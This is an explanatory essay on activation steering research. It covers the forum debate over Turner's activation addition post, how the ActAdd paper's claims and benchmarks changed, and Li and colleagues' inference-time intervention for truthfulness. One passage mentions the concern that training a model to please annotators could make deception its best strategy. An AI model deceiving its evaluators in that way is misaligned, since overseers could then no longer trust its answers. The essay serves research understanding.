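Turner had defended the "new way" language in his discussion with Kwa and Dan H. He wrote that task vectors belong to fine-tuning, a familiar and well-studied way of changing models. Activation additions had "jolted" him because they gave a different kind of access to models. He had found only two earlier papers on steering language models by adding vectors to their activations, one from 2022 and one from 2023.

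### Is averaging the same as a gradient step?

One of jsteinhardt's two claims of similarity that are technical enough to check is that simple averaging is "more or less the same as one step of gradient descent". If that is true, the team's claim to be the first to work without optimization describes only a difference of degree from earlier work.

The comment doesn't say which objective the gradient belongs to, but there is a natural choice for which the statement is exact. Take a probe with a weight vector w that gives an activation h the probability σ(w·h) of having some property, where σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This is a logistic classifier without a bias term. Training minimises the average of −log(probability given to the correct answer) over n examples. If yᵢ is 1 for examples with the property and 0 for the others, the gradient of that loss is

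(1/n) · Σ (σ(w·hᵢ) − yᵢ) · hᵢ

Start with w at zero. Then σ(0) = ½ for every example, so each positive example contributes −½hᵢ to the sum and each negative one +½hᵢ. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the mean activations of the two groups. If the groups are the same size, each has n/2 members, and the gradient becomes

(1/n) · (−½ · (n/2) · μ₊ + ½ · (n/2) · μ₋) = −¼ (μ₊ − μ₋)

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so one step of size η gives w = (η/4)(μ₊ − μ₋). This is the difference-in-means vector scaled by η/4, and the coefficient c absorbs the scaling.

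In the toy model with three numbers per activation, the probe matches the difference-in-means after one training step but not after two. The positive activations were (2, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1), the negative ones were (0, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 2), and the difference of the means was (1, 1, −1). One step of size 4 from zero gives w = (1, 1, −1). A second step of the same size gives about (0.19, 0.64, −2.45), a clearly different direction, because the probe already classifies the positive examples well and now mostly corrects its errors on the negative ones. A fully trained probe can therefore end up far from the difference-in-means.

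The match also depends on having equal numbers of positive and negative examples. With three positive examples for every negative one, the first gradient is −½(¾μ₊ − ¼μ₋), which in general doesn't point along the difference. Turner's team used one prompt on each side, so their "Love" minus "Hate" vector at a given position is what a probe would learn in one step from two examples.

The argument doesn't carry over to Subramani and colleagues, because their search maximises the probability of one chosen sentence. It uses no labelled activations and no positive and negative groups, so there are no group means to subtract. The gradient is backpropagated through all the layers after the point where the vector is added, and it depends on the sentence and on everything those layers compute, so even the first step need not point along a difference between activations.

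So jsteinhardt's claim links the post more closely to work that steers with probe directions. The team's appendix cites an example by Neel Nanda, who added probe vectors to a model trained on the board game Othello and changed its moves. The post still differs from the paper that the team named as its closest related work.

The team also argued that the distinction matters because a vector from plain subtraction can change the output sensibly only if some linear structure is already present in the model, whereas a search might find a working vector without it. This is a good argument against Subramani's method, which fits its vector to the output, but a much weaker one against probes. A probe is trained only on activations and labels, so a probe direction that steers the model is similar evidence of existing linear structure.

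### Are activations and weights interchangeable?

The other claim is that a researcher can modify either activations or weights, and that an idea that works for one usually works for the other. Task vectors and steering vectors would then be two versions of the same thing. The post described task vectors as a "dual" version of activation additions (the quotation marks are in the original), which encouraged the comparison.

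Steering that adds the same vector c·v at every position is exactly equivalent to changing a bias from b to b + c·v, an identity that Xu and colleagues use. The last operation of each MLP in GPT-2 has such a bias, so anyone could save a model steered there as an ordinary weights file. Subtracting the original weights from the new ones, as Ilharco and colleagues do, gives a task vector that equals c·v in that bias and zero everywhere else.

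The team describes its method in similar terms, as "adding a bias to the forward pass", in the *gpt2 steering paper announcement*, the notice on Turner's website for the paper that Turner and colleagues later made out of the post. But a bias adds the same vector at every position, and the method in the post doesn't. For the prompt "I hate you because", the model's input is a start marker followed by the four words. The steering prompts "Love" and "Hate" begin with the same marker, so their activations cancel at that position. The method adds one shift at "I" and a different one at "hate", and nothing at "you", "because" or the words the model generates. No value of b reproduces this pattern. Imitating it with weights would require a way to detect the second and third positions, which is a far more elaborate change than editing one term.

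Most task vectors, in turn, have no equivalent steering vector, because fine-tuning usually changes the matrices as well as the biases, and the shift from a changed matrix depends on the activation. For example, if a model computes 2a + 1 from a single-number activation a, steering by 3 gives 2a + 4 for every input. Raising the weight from 2 to 3 instead adds a, which varies with the input. A steering vector and a task vector are equivalent only when the steering is the same at every position and fine-tuning changed only a bias.

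Turner was therefore right that the two methods differ, and the commenter who stressed the data requirements was right that researchers obtain the vectors in very different ways. But jsteinhardt's claim was about what usually works, so a difference in the arithmetic doesn't refute it. The head-to-head test that Dan H requested would have provided direct evidence about it.

Kwa and Dan H also disagreed over whether methods that work on activations or on weights would matter more for safety. Kwa preferred activations because the dangerous consequences of a future system's reasoning might be hard to trace back to its weights. Dan H replied that a behaviour a model rarely activates might be easier to find in its weights, and that he would want both versions of any method. Turner thought activation additions would have extreme advantages over task vectors if they could switch a model's priorities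 on and off, but would probably matter less if they only changed its style superficially. He did not yet know which was the case.

### Should a forum post meet a paper's standard?

Dan H argued that a related-work section lets busy readers see quickly whether something is new, which is essential when there are many papers. He said reviewers penalise papers that mention relevant work without explicitly contrasting it with their own. The post's first version had treated the task-vector paper roughly this way. He held that changing activations and changing weights are similar enough to call for a conceptual comparison or, preferably, experiments. A commenter objected that Dan H's own papers often give related work half a sentence each. Dan H answered that he tends to work in areas with few close relatives, and that in one paper with two close relatives his team had spent about half the text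 comparing against them.

Dan H applied the academic standard to questions of priority too. The commenter who had defended the method's efficiency pointed out that users of the image generator Stable Diffusion had been adding and subtracting weights since October 2022, two months before the task-vector paper. Dan H replied that priority usually goes by the date of the first full-length preprint, since otherwise people would race to publish snippets before doing careful work. By that rule, the May post doesn't establish priority for Turner's team either. Their date would be August 2023, when their preprint came out, after Li and colleagues' inference-time intervention had appeared in June.

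The opposing view was that a forum should have a lower bar for entry than a journal. One participant compared posting on LessWrong to submitting a manuscript, with the comments as the review. On that view, a missing reference is not a failure, because a commenter will supply it. The thread partly supports this, since readers added papers on language models and diffusion models that the appendix lacked. The same participant conceded that the site had no good way to mark which posts were finished. Ruby, another moderator, had earlier told jsteinhardt that he had considered a standard article format for alignment posts, but that it would be hard to design one that improved posts without constraining them.

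Forum discussion differs from peer review in that many readers vote and leave before any correction arrives. It is also faster, and Turner's team responded to the criticism while the discussion was still going on. Some readers outside the forum were already treating the post as a paper. A commenter reported that a reading group at DeepMind had discussed it and wondered why there was no preprint.

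The team moved references out of the footnotes, added subheadings and a paragraph on task vectors, and removed the misleading break. They did not change the contested phrase. The copy on Turner's website, which includes a note from December 2024, still has the heading about a new way of interacting with LLMs. Turner thanked jsteinhardt for the long comment and expected it to improve the paper. By then, the team was preparing the paper with Gavin Leech, an academic researcher.

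## How the activation addition paper changed its terms, tests and claims

The activation addition paper came out in August 2023, three months after the GPT-2-XL post by the same team, and went through revisions for more than a year. The team announced it on the forums, posted several versions to a preprint server, and submitted it to ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Gavin Leech, who joined as a co-author after the forum argument, keeps the text of the submission on his website. The algorithm hardly changed between versions, but the team changed the title, the opening problem, the experiments and the claims. In the submission, they withdrew the boldest claim of the previous preprint.

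| Version | Title | Opening problem | Tests | Compared with | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023, announcement and first preprint | *Activation Addition: Steering Language Models Without Optimization* | Altering a model's behaviour predictably | Perplexity and word counts for weddings, factual recall, running time | The unsteered model | Broad control without harm to unrelated abilities |
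| October 2024 preprint | *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* | Prompting and fine-tuning don't bring out everything a model can do | The earlier tests, plus toxicity and film-review sentiment | Prompting and several decoding methods, including FUDGE and PREADD | State of the art on detoxification and on turning negative text positive |
| ICLR 2025 submission text | As in October 2024 | As in October 2024 | As in October 2024, plus a second toxicity dataset | Prompting, FUDGE, PREADD, SelfDebias, Language Model Arithmetic | Substantial control, short of the state of the art |

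The team posted other preprints in between, including one in June 2024.

### The algorithm

Activation addition (ActAdd) needs two prompts, a layer and a coefficient. One prompt stands for the property the user wants and the other for its opposite or its absence, for example "weddings" and a single space. Turner and colleagues give the procedure in pseudocode, which comes to this:

1. If the two prompts differ in length, add filler tokens to the end of the shorter one.
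2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream entering the chosen layer at every token position.
3. Subtract the second prompt's activations from the first's, position by position.
4. Run the model on the user's own text up to the same layer.
5. Multiply the differences by the coefficient, add them to the activations of the user's text, starting at the first position, and let the model continue.

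With pᵢ and qᵢ for the activations of the two prompts at position i, the change is

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + c·(pᵢ − qᵢ)

for every position that the steering prompts cover. Activations at later positions get nothing added.

One of the team's examples pairs "I talk about weddings constantly" with "I do not talk about weddings constantly". If every word is one token, the first prompt has five tokens and the second has seven, so the method adds two filler tokens to the first. The first difference is zero because both prompts start with "I" and a model of this kind computes each activation only from the text up to that point. After that, the words no longer line up. The method subtracts the activation for "do" from the one for "talk", "not" from "about" and "talk" from "weddings", and at the sixth position it subtracts "weddings" from a filler. The result mixes the intended contrast between talking and not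 talking about weddings with unintended differences caused by word order.

The user's text in the example is "I went up to my friend and said". The method adds a different shift at each of the six words from "went" to "and", and nothing at "I", "said" or any word the model then writes. The change can reach "said" and the generated words only through attention heads that read from the altered positions. Steering still works, at least in the printed sample, where the model continues with a speech about an episode of "Wedding Season".

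Turner and colleagues chose settings for activation addition with a simple grid search, mostly over coefficients from 3 to 20 and layers 6 to 24, and always aligned the steering prompts with the start of the text. They concede that having to find these settings makes the method less convenient than writing a prompt, though they found that the same values usually work across steering vectors. The method also requires access to the model's activations, so ordinary customers of commercial models can't use it.

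### From "value editing" to "activation engineering"

The first name dropped was "algebraic value editing", which Thomas Kwa had called pretentious in the forum thread. The August 2023 announcement replaced it with "activation addition" and described the old name as "theory-laden". The same sentence on Turner's website uses "assumption-laden". Either adjective fits, since the old name implied that a vector changes a model's values, and the experiments had shown only changes in the model's text.

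The team coined the umbrella name "activation engineering" in the May post. In the first preprint, they described the approach as "pioneered by" Subramani and colleagues, who searched for steering vectors, and by Hernandez and colleagues, who in 2023 learned how a model encodes facts in its activations and edited them there. By October 2024, the abstract included the phrase "we introduce activation engineering". The two statements are compatible if "introduce" refers to the name, but a reader of the abstract will probably take it to refer to the technique.

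The wording changed slightly again in the ICLR submission. Turner and colleagues write in the abstract that they introduce "a form of" activation engineering, and in the list of contributions that they unify past literature to introduce it. Later, they define activation engineering with a citation to Dathathri and colleagues' 2019 Plug and Play paper and still call that method an early antecedent. The credit to earlier work never disappeared, and it sits in the related-work section, which jsteinhardt had complained that forum readers don't get to see.

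That section had grown to resemble the overview jsteinhardt gave in the thread. It begins with vision research and the "smile" direction, lists decoding methods among the ways of influencing a model, and ends with activation patching. A small table sorts methods by whether they change weights or activations and by where the vector comes from. Ilharco and colleagues' task vectors, which are differences after fine-tuning applied to weights, are in a cell of their own. Dathathri, Subramani and Hernandez are grouped together for gradient searches on activations. ActAdd is grouped with Li and colleagues' inference-time intervention because both use differences between prompt pairs. The relation between ActAdd and task vectors is clearer in this table than in the post, which had explained it with a footnote and the word "dual" in quotation marks.

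The change of title swapped the method's name for the name of the whole family. It also lost "Without Optimization", the phrase on which the team had rested its claim to priority in May 2023. The idea survives in the abstract, where the team notes that the method needs no machine optimization and only a single pair of data points. On Leech's page, above the submission text, there is an older and shorter summary that calls ActAdd "the first? alignment method" to do without training data or gradient descent. The question mark is in the original. (The paper now has two titles in circulation, and later authors cite it under both.)

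The vocabulary of goals, which the May post had taken from shard theory, lasted longest. In October 2024, even with the new benchmarks in place, the team speculated that steering changes a model's "currently-active (mixture of) goals" and suggested that prompts work in a similar way. They concluded that activation engineering lets people reweight a model's goals as it runs. They also still offered users "a novel way to interact with LLMs", nearly the phrase that jsteinhardt had called misleading 17 months earlier.

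None of these phrases appears in the text on Leech's site. That text was converted from the LaTeX source without the figures and some tables, so a sentence missing there is weaker evidence than one missing from the original file. But the conclusion has been rewritten throughout, and it now reports "good results on topic steering and mixed results on toxicity reduction and sentiment shift".

### A new opening problem

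The August 2023 announcement called ActAdd an "alignment method", but Turner and colleagues open the submission text with performance. They write that language models have abilities people don't know how to bring out, and they call this gap an "elicitation overhang". Their evidence is that asking a model to think step by step raises its scores on many benchmarks without giving it new information, so the model must already have had the ability.

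The paper then argues that some abilities may be out of reach of any prompt. For example, a model trained to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may contain machinery for both eloquence and mathematics. But if it has learned its training data accurately, it will give eloquent mathematical prose a very low probability, because the data contains none, and there may be no prompt that produces it. Adding a vector might activate both kinds of machinery at once.

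This is a thought experiment, and the paper's experiments don't test it. Weddings, politeness about people one hates and cheerful film reviews can all be requested in a prompt. The tests can only show the weaker point that a vector sometimes works better than a prompt, as the figures below show it did on film reviews.

The reframing is still a real change. The argument doesn't assume that a model has goals, and readers with no interest in AI risk can care about abilities that prompts fail to bring out.

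### The first tests: weddings and general knowledge

For the 2023 paper, the team wanted evidence beyond the striking samples in the post. They took 300,000 documents from OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. Half of the documents contained at least one of nine wedding-related words, such as "bride" and "honeymoon". The team split the documents into sentences and measured how well GPT-2-XL predicted them with and without the "weddings" vector.

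If X is the average gain in log-probability per token from steering, the ratio of the steered model's perplexity to the unsteered model's is

ratio = e^(−X)

A gain of 0.04 gives a ratio of about 0.96, or a 4% drop in perplexity from steering. The team found roughly this drop in documents where 3% of the words were about weddings, the top of the range. In documents with no such words, the ratio stayed at about 1. The post had reported a 12.5% drop on its own wedding sentences, so the effect was smaller on the broader test material, although the two sets of text are too different for a strict comparison.

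A perplexity ratio near 1 on unrelated text does not show that steering has no effect there. A reader of the announcement suggested that steering probably makes wedding words more likely in such text too, but by too little to register. For example, if steering raised the probability of "wedding" from 0.0001 to 0.001 at some point in a text about shipping, the model would be ten times as likely to produce the word there. The other words together would lose less than a thousandth of their probability, so the perplexity of the text would barely change.

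To see which tokens steering made more likely, the team compared the steered and unsteered probabilities of about 500,000 tokens from 500 documents. For most tokens the differences formed a bell curve around the average, but there was a long tail of large increases, mostly for tokens about weddings. The tokens whose probability fell most had no obvious theme.

The team then tested the vector on generated text. For each layer where they could add it, they had the model complete "I went up to my friend and said" 200 times, using the same settings, fixed in advance, and counted the completions that contained a wedding word. Adding the vector at the first layer already worked. The effect peaked at layer 6, where over 90% of completions mentioned weddings, against about 2% without steering, and then declined, almost vanishing by layer 35 of 48.

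In the submission text, Turner and colleagues state that the perplexity experiment used layer 16, but the 90% figure comes from layer 6. The evidence that steering leaves unrelated text alone and the evidence that it is powerful therefore come from different settings, so they don't show that one vector did both.

To check for side effects on knowledge, the team used ConceptNet, a set of everyday facts with a gap to fill, such as "A salad spinner is used to remove" (answer: "water"). They measured P@K, the share of items for which the right answer is among the model's K most probable next tokens. GPT-2-XL scored about 10% at K = 1 and about 50% at K = 100. Across values of K, the scores were almost the same with and without the wedding vector. This is good evidence that the vector did little harm to the model's knowledge, but it is limited because GPT-2-XL knew few of the answers to begin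 with.

The last of the 2023 tests measured how much ActAdd slowed models down. The delay, as a fraction of normal running time, shrank as models grew from 124 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

All of these experiments compare a model with the vector to the same model without it. They show that the method has an effect and roughly what its drawbacks are, but not whether it works better than other methods, which was a large part of what critics in the forum thread had asked. By October 2024 the team had added a broader test, in which GPT-3.5 judged steered text on a range of topics. It rated the text between 5% and 20% more relevant to the target on every topic except art.

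### Toxicity and sentiment in October 2024

The October 2024 preprint uses the two benchmarks that a controllable-generation researcher would look for first. RealToxicityPrompts (Gehman et al., 2020) is a set of sentence openings from the web that may lead a model to write abusive text. An automatic scorer rates the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 1, where lower is better. In the IMDb test, the model has to continue a film review with the opposite sentiment.

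To have "a common scale", the team took most of its baselines, along with their results, from the 2023 paper in which Pei and colleagues presented their own method, PREADD.

- FUDGE trains a classifier to predict, from an unfinished text, whether the finished one will have the wanted attribute. It then reweights the candidates for the next token accordingly.
- PREADD runs the model twice, once normally and once with an extra instruction in front of the text, and uses the difference between the two sets of output scores to push the next token towards or away from what the instruction asks for.

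PREADD is similar to ActAdd in that both take the difference between two runs of the model, but ActAdd does this with intermediate activations and PREADD with output logits.

On OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model Meta released in 2022, ActAdd lowered average toxicity from 0.134 to 0.112. The best competing method, PREADD-D, reached 0.122, and FUDGE reached 0.128. Perplexity rose from 8.9 to 13.8 with ActAdd, compared with 56.6 for PREADD-D. On Llama 3, which was less toxic to begin with, ActAdd lowered toxicity from 0.114 to 0.108 with almost no loss of fluency. The team claimed state-of-the-art results based on these figures.

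The table supports the toxicity claim, but it oddly omits a method by Gu and colleagues with a reported toxicity of only 0.043. The team had a good reason to leave it out, since they couldn't reproduce the result. They also objected that its perplexity of 54.6 was too high for practical use, but they kept PREADD-D, the second-best method, which had a higher perplexity.

The sentiment claim is less well supported. The preprint's abstract describes ActAdd as state of the art at turning negative reviews positive, and ActAdd does have the highest score for that task, 66.9%, but on Llama 3. On OPT, where the preprint also reports a score for PREADD, ActAdd scored 56.4% and PREADD 62.4%. In ActAdd's favour, Llama 3 without steering scored slightly lower than OPT (41.7% against 44.5%), so the newer model did not start from a higher baseline, and PREADD's perplexity on OPT was about three times ActAdd's.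 Someone could reasonably prefer ActAdd on those numbers, but they don't establish that it is better at the task.

In the other direction, from positive to negative, the team wrote that only one method beat ActAdd and that it did so with a large loss of fluency. That method was PREADD, which scored 63.1% to ActAdd's 43.2% but had a perplexity of 68.4 to ActAdd's 24.2. The claim is wrong as printed, because their own table shows that FUDGE also beat ActAdd, scoring 53.2% with nearly the same perplexity (25.1). The team may have discounted FUDGE because its text was somewhat less relevant to the original review.

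### The same methods under one set of conditions

For the ICLR submission, Turner and colleagues reran the comparison on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with more samples and new competing methods. (The model is Llama 3.1 in the text but Llama 3 in the heading of the toxicity table.) The most important new method is Language Model Arithmetic (Dekoninck et al., 2024), which combines the outputs of several models, and optionally a classifier, by solving an optimization problem. Turner and colleagues point out that it needs several trained models, while ActAdd doesn't. They also added a second toxicity dataset, made from posts on 4chan's politics board /pol/, which is notorious for abuse.

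The table compares the two rounds of toxicity results. Each pair of figures is average toxicity followed by perplexity, and lower is better for both.

| Method | October 2024, OPT, RealToxicityPrompts | Submission, Llama, RealToxicityPrompts | Submission, Llama, /pol/ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.134 / 8.9 | 0.127 / 16.0 | 0.323 / 19.3 |
| ActAdd | 0.112 / 13.8 | 0.101 / 20.4 | 0.305 / 48.0 |
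| PREADD | 0.122 / 56.6 | 0.099 / 16.7 | 0.234 / 19.3 |
| FUDGE | 0.128 / 22.1 | 0.103 / 16.2 | 0.269 / 20.5 |
| Language Model Arithmetic with classifier | no result | 0.090 / 16.1 | 0.205 / 18.7 |

On RealToxicityPrompts, ActAdd cut toxicity by 20%, compared with 29% for the best method. It ranked third of six, close to PREADD and FUDGE, but had the worst perplexity. On /pol/, it cut toxicity by 6%, the smallest reduction of any method, compared with 37% for the best. Its perplexity there was two and a half times that of the unsteered model, while every other method's perplexity was below 23.

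Sentiment followed the same pattern. These are the percentages of reviews that each method turned round.

| Method | Positive to negative, October 2024 | Negative to positive, October 2024 | Positive to negative, submission | Negative to positive, submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 17.5 (OPT) | 44.5 (OPT) | 20.7 | 20.0 |
| Prompting | 30.7 | 36.5 | 26.5 | 24.6 |
| ActAdd | 43.2 (OPT) | 56.4 (OPT) | 39.5 | 34.9 |
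| FUDGE | 53.2 | 55.1 | 36.7 | 30.2 |
| PREADD | 63.1 | 62.4 | 42.0 | 33.9 |
| Language Model Arithmetic with classifier | no result | no result | 47.1 | 45.9 |

The unsteered score for negative-to-positive reviews fell from 44.5% to 20.0% between the rounds, so the figures can be compared only within a column. In the submission, ActAdd is ahead of FUDGE in both directions and slightly ahead of PREADD in one. It beats prompting by 13 points in one direction and 10 in the other, which is the paper's best support for the claim that vectors can do things that prompting can't. Its output is again less fluent, with a perplexity of about 29 in both directions, while no other method went above 20.4.

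Turner and colleagues acknowledge in the abstract that ActAdd "does not achieve SOTA" (state of the art). In the discussion, they explain that it initially seemed to do so on detoxification and one kind of sentiment steering, but that stronger methods had since come out and that their standardised tests on /pol/ showed no robust advantage.

The first half of that explanation covers Language Model Arithmetic but not PREADD, which ActAdd had beaten on toxicity in the October table. In the new table, PREADD is level with ActAdd on RealToxicityPrompts and far ahead on /pol/. This reflects a change in testing, not an improvement to PREADD. In October, PREADD's perplexity was more than six times that of unsteered OPT, which suggested that it badly damaged the text. In the submission, it is only 4% above that of the unsteered model. The team had taken the October figure from Pei and colleagues'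 paper, and papers differ in which model they use to score perplexity, so the first table most likely compared scores from different models. The change in the model being steered may also account for some of the gap.

Researchers often borrow published results, which saves a great deal of computing. But this can let a method hold the state of the art for a few months without ever having been better than its rivals. The team deserves credit for repeating the comparison under one set of conditions and publishing the results.

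The revised paper is inconsistent about whether steering harms general performance. In the abstract, the team now claims only that ActAdd "sometimes" preserves performance on unrelated tasks, and they list a substantial rise in perplexity among the limitations. A few paragraphs later, in a passage on value alignment, they still suggest that activation engineering can redirect a model "without damaging general performance". The older summary at the top of Leech's page makes much the same claim.

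The preprint server, where readers usually find the paper, still shows the October 2024 text, and the abstract there still includes the claim that ActAdd is the state of the art for detoxification. The text that withdraws this claim is on a co-author's personal website and in the conference submission.

### Was the paper rewritten for NLP reviewers?

Some of the evidence fits a simple account in which the inventors repackaged an alignment idea for NLP reviewers. The added tasks are standard in controllable text generation, the baselines came as a set from a paper in that field, and discussion of values and goals shrank as benchmarks were added.

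The venues fit less well with the idea that the team was writing for NLP reviewers. The team laid out the first preprint in the template of AAAI, a general conference on artificial intelligence, so they were thinking of academic reviewers from the start, when all the tests were still about weddings. In the acknowledgments of October 2024 they thank an anonymous reviewer from ICML, a general machine-learning conference, for "extremely thoughtful comments". ICLR is also a general machine-learning conference, so none of the three specializes in NLP. Reviewers at all three still expect a new method to be compared with existing ones on shared tests, and for a method that changes the tone and topic of text, the existing tests were those of controllable generation. The team could therefore have adopted RealToxicityPrompts and FUDGE without thinking about NLP reviewers.

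Another possible influence is the forum, where toxicity had already come up as a suitable test and jsteinhardt had pointed the team to controllable text generation. However, the toxicity and sentiment tables in both 2024 texts don't include the comparison with task vectors that Dan H wanted.

The other possible explanation is a change in who did the work. Turner and David Udell had written most of the post. According to the contributions list in the October 2024 preprint, Leech designed new experiments, formalised the algorithm and evaluations, reviewed the literature and wrote the main text from the post. Juan Vazquez, who joined later, ran the experiments on Llama 3 and OPT. Leech reports on his page that he contributed 190 hours. An academic who takes over the writing and literature review of a forum post will probably produce something that looks like an academic paper, regardless of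 who reviews it.

More than one of these explanations could be true, and any account of the motive is an inference. The team doesn't attribute the new benchmarks to a reviewer, a forum critic or a co-author. Leech's page classes the paper as a preprint and links to its submission on OpenReview, the site ICLR uses for reviews.

Turner and colleagues kept a paragraph headed "Value alignment of LLMs" through every change of title and test, which counts against the idea that they were hiding where the work came from. In October 2024 the paragraph was full of the forum's vocabulary, including "alignment tax", the performance lost or extra effort needed when developers choose a safer system. The submission text drops that term but still looks forward to successor methods with some equivalent of a "Be helpful" vector, and to progress on safety that leaves a model's abilities intact. The "Be helpful"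 vector descends directly from the "be nice" vector in the May post. No test in the submission measures helpfulness, honesty or a model's willingness to accept correction, so the paragraph rests on results about weddings, insults and film reviews.

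## Inference-time intervention and representation engineering

In June 2023, between the GPT-2-XL post and the first activation addition preprint, a group at Harvard University released a method for making language models answer questions more truthfully. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) noted that a model can give a wrong answer in one context and the right one in another, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. They wanted to know how much of that information was present in the activations, and whether shifting the activations would bring it out in the model's answers.

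"Inference-Time Intervention" uses TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, such as the belief that scholars once thought the Earth was flat. Each question has several true and several false answers, giving 5,918 labelled question-and-answer pairs. The paper stresses that avoiding common misconceptions is only one aspect of truthfulness.

### From probes to a shift

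Inference-time intervention (ITI) works on the outputs of attention heads before they enter the residual stream. Li and colleagues developed it on LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta:

1. Run the model on every question joined to one of its answers, and record the output of each attention head at the last token.
2. For each head, train a probe on four fifths of the records to tell true answers from false ones, and measure its accuracy on the remaining fifth.
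3. Rank the heads by probe accuracy and keep the best K.
4. For each of these heads, compute a direction θ that points from false to true, and the standard deviation s of the head's activations along it.
5. While the model writes an answer, add α·s·θ to the output of each chosen head, and do so again for every new token.

Most probes did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the best one, on a head in the 14th layer, reached 83.3%. After trying a range of values, Li and colleagues settled on K = 48 and α = 15, which means shifting the activations of 48 of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads by 15 standard deviations along θ. This is far outside a head's normal range, and the model probably tolerates it only because each head contributes a small part of the residual stream.

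Li and colleagues considered two sources for θ: the weight vector of the trained probe, and the mean activation on true answers minus the mean on false ones. They call the second "mass mean shift", but it is the same as difference-in-means. They tuned the strength separately for each direction and scored answers by whether they were both true and informative. LLaMA-7B scored 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with a random direction, 34.8% with the probe direction and 42.3% with the mass mean shift.

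In the forum thread, jsteinhardt had pointed out that averaging resembles a gradient step, but this holds only for the first step of training a probe. Li and colleagues trained their probes fully, and the mass mean shift performed quite differently from the probe direction. It did better, but part of its advantage came with greater disturbance to the model's ordinary predictions.

Restricting the shift to a few heads also helped. When Li and colleagues shifted all heads at once, the score was only 35.4% at the best strength.

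### What the shift gained and what it cost

In the table, the "true and informative" score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by replying "I have no comment" to everything. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models judged the answers. The multiple-choice score is how often the model gives a true answer a higher probability than every false one. Cross-entropy measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better. In the LLaMA-7B rows, each method that used TruthfulQA data used only 5% of the questions. Alpaca and Vicuna are other groups' versions of LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned to follow instructions. For these two models, Li and colleagues found the directions on one half of the questions and tested on the other.

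| Model and method | True and informative | True | Multiple choice | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% | 31.6% | 25.7% | 2.16 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on the answers | 36.1% | 47.1% | 24.2% | 2.10 |
| LLaMA-7B, example answers in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% | 32.5% | no figure |
| LLaMA-7B with ITI | 43.5% | 49.1% | 25.9% | 2.48 |
| LLaMA-7B, example answers and ITI | 51.4% | 53.5% | 32.5% | no figure |
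| Alpaca | 32.5% | 32.7% | 27.8% | 2.56 |
| Alpaca with ITI | 65.1% | 66.6% | 31.9% | 2.92 |
| Vicuna | 51.5% | 55.6% | 33.3% | 2.63 |
| Vicuna with ITI | 74.0% | 88.6% | 38.9% | 3.36 |

In their abstract, Li and colleagues report that Alpaca's truthfulness rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. These scores combine truthfulness and informativeness, although Alpaca's scores for truth alone are almost the same. Vicuna's two scores differ more. Dividing its combined score by its truth score suggests that the share of its answers that were informative fell from about 93% to about 84%, so some of the gain in truth came from saying less. Li and colleagues describe this trade-off, reporting that as they raised α, the model answered "I have no comment" more often, and the combined score first rose and then fell.

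On plain LLaMA-7B, putting example answers in the prompt beat ITI by six points, and adding ITI to the examples gained less than two. In their conclusion, Li and colleagues write that ITI achieves a significant boost "over current methods", which is too strong for that model. But Turner and colleagues did not compare their method with others in their first preprint, so ITI was tested harder in 2023.

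Perplexity is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy. ITI raised LLaMA-7B's cross-entropy on ordinary text from 2.16 to 2.48, which increased its perplexity by roughly 38%, from about 8.7 to about 11.9. Vicuna's perplexity more than doubled, from about 14 to about 29. Li and colleagues call the increase relatively low.

Without further tuning, the same directions also raised multiple-choice accuracy on other question sets, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real Google queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, an exam-style test of many subjects. These gains are modest, but they make it less likely that the directions only capture a quirk of TruthfulQA.

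### An intervention that works offline

ITI adds a fixed vector at each chosen head, so the shifts within a layer sum to one constant vector. Li and colleagues point out that one can add this constant to the bias of the layer's output projection, and they published a Llama 2 model edited this way that needs no intervention at run time. The edit matches ITI exactly only if ITI also shifts the tokens of the question.

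Unlike activation addition, "inference-time intervention" (ITI) can be applied before inference, so the name makes more sense as a contrast with training. Li and colleagues compare ITI with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which needs many annotations, whereas they located the truthful heads with as few as 40 samples. They also worry that training a model to please an annotator might make some form of deception its best strategy. This is a standard concern in AI alignment, so their paper is closer to the forum's interests than one would expect from its benchmark tables.

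"Inference-Time Intervention" classifies ITI as "activation editing", along with the work of Hernandez and colleagues on editing facts and an earlier study, also by Kenneth Li and others, that changed the internal board state of a model trained on Othello moves. The paper puts "steering" in quotation marks and says that steering vectors, "both trained and hand-selected", can transfer style in language models. The trained vectors are from Subramani and colleagues, and the hand-selected ones are from the GPT-2-XL post. "Style transfer" accurately describes the sentiment experiment by Subramani and colleagues but only part of the post, which also changed what a model wrote about.

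Li and colleagues traced the idea of perturbing activations back to "plug-and-play controllable text generation methods" from NLP, citing Dathathri and colleagues first. They noted that those older methods need repeated forward and backward passes. Their paper appeared the same summer as the first activation addition preprint. Its reference list includes a post marked as published "In AI Alignment Forum", so they were reading both the NLP and alignment literatures.

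### Representation engineering as transparency

The second paper, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), came out in October 2023. The team of 21 came from several universities and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. They set out to "identify and characterize the emerging area of representation engineering", or RepE, rather than present a single technique, and called most of their own methods baselines for others to improve on.

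Zou and colleagues described their goal as transparency. They argued that people know little about how language models work inside, which makes it hard to spot wrong associations or hidden abilities. The main existing approach was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network through its individual neurons and the circuits connecting them. Zou and colleagues thought this too laborious, because finding each circuit took considerable manual effort, and they doubted that circuits could explain everything even in principle.

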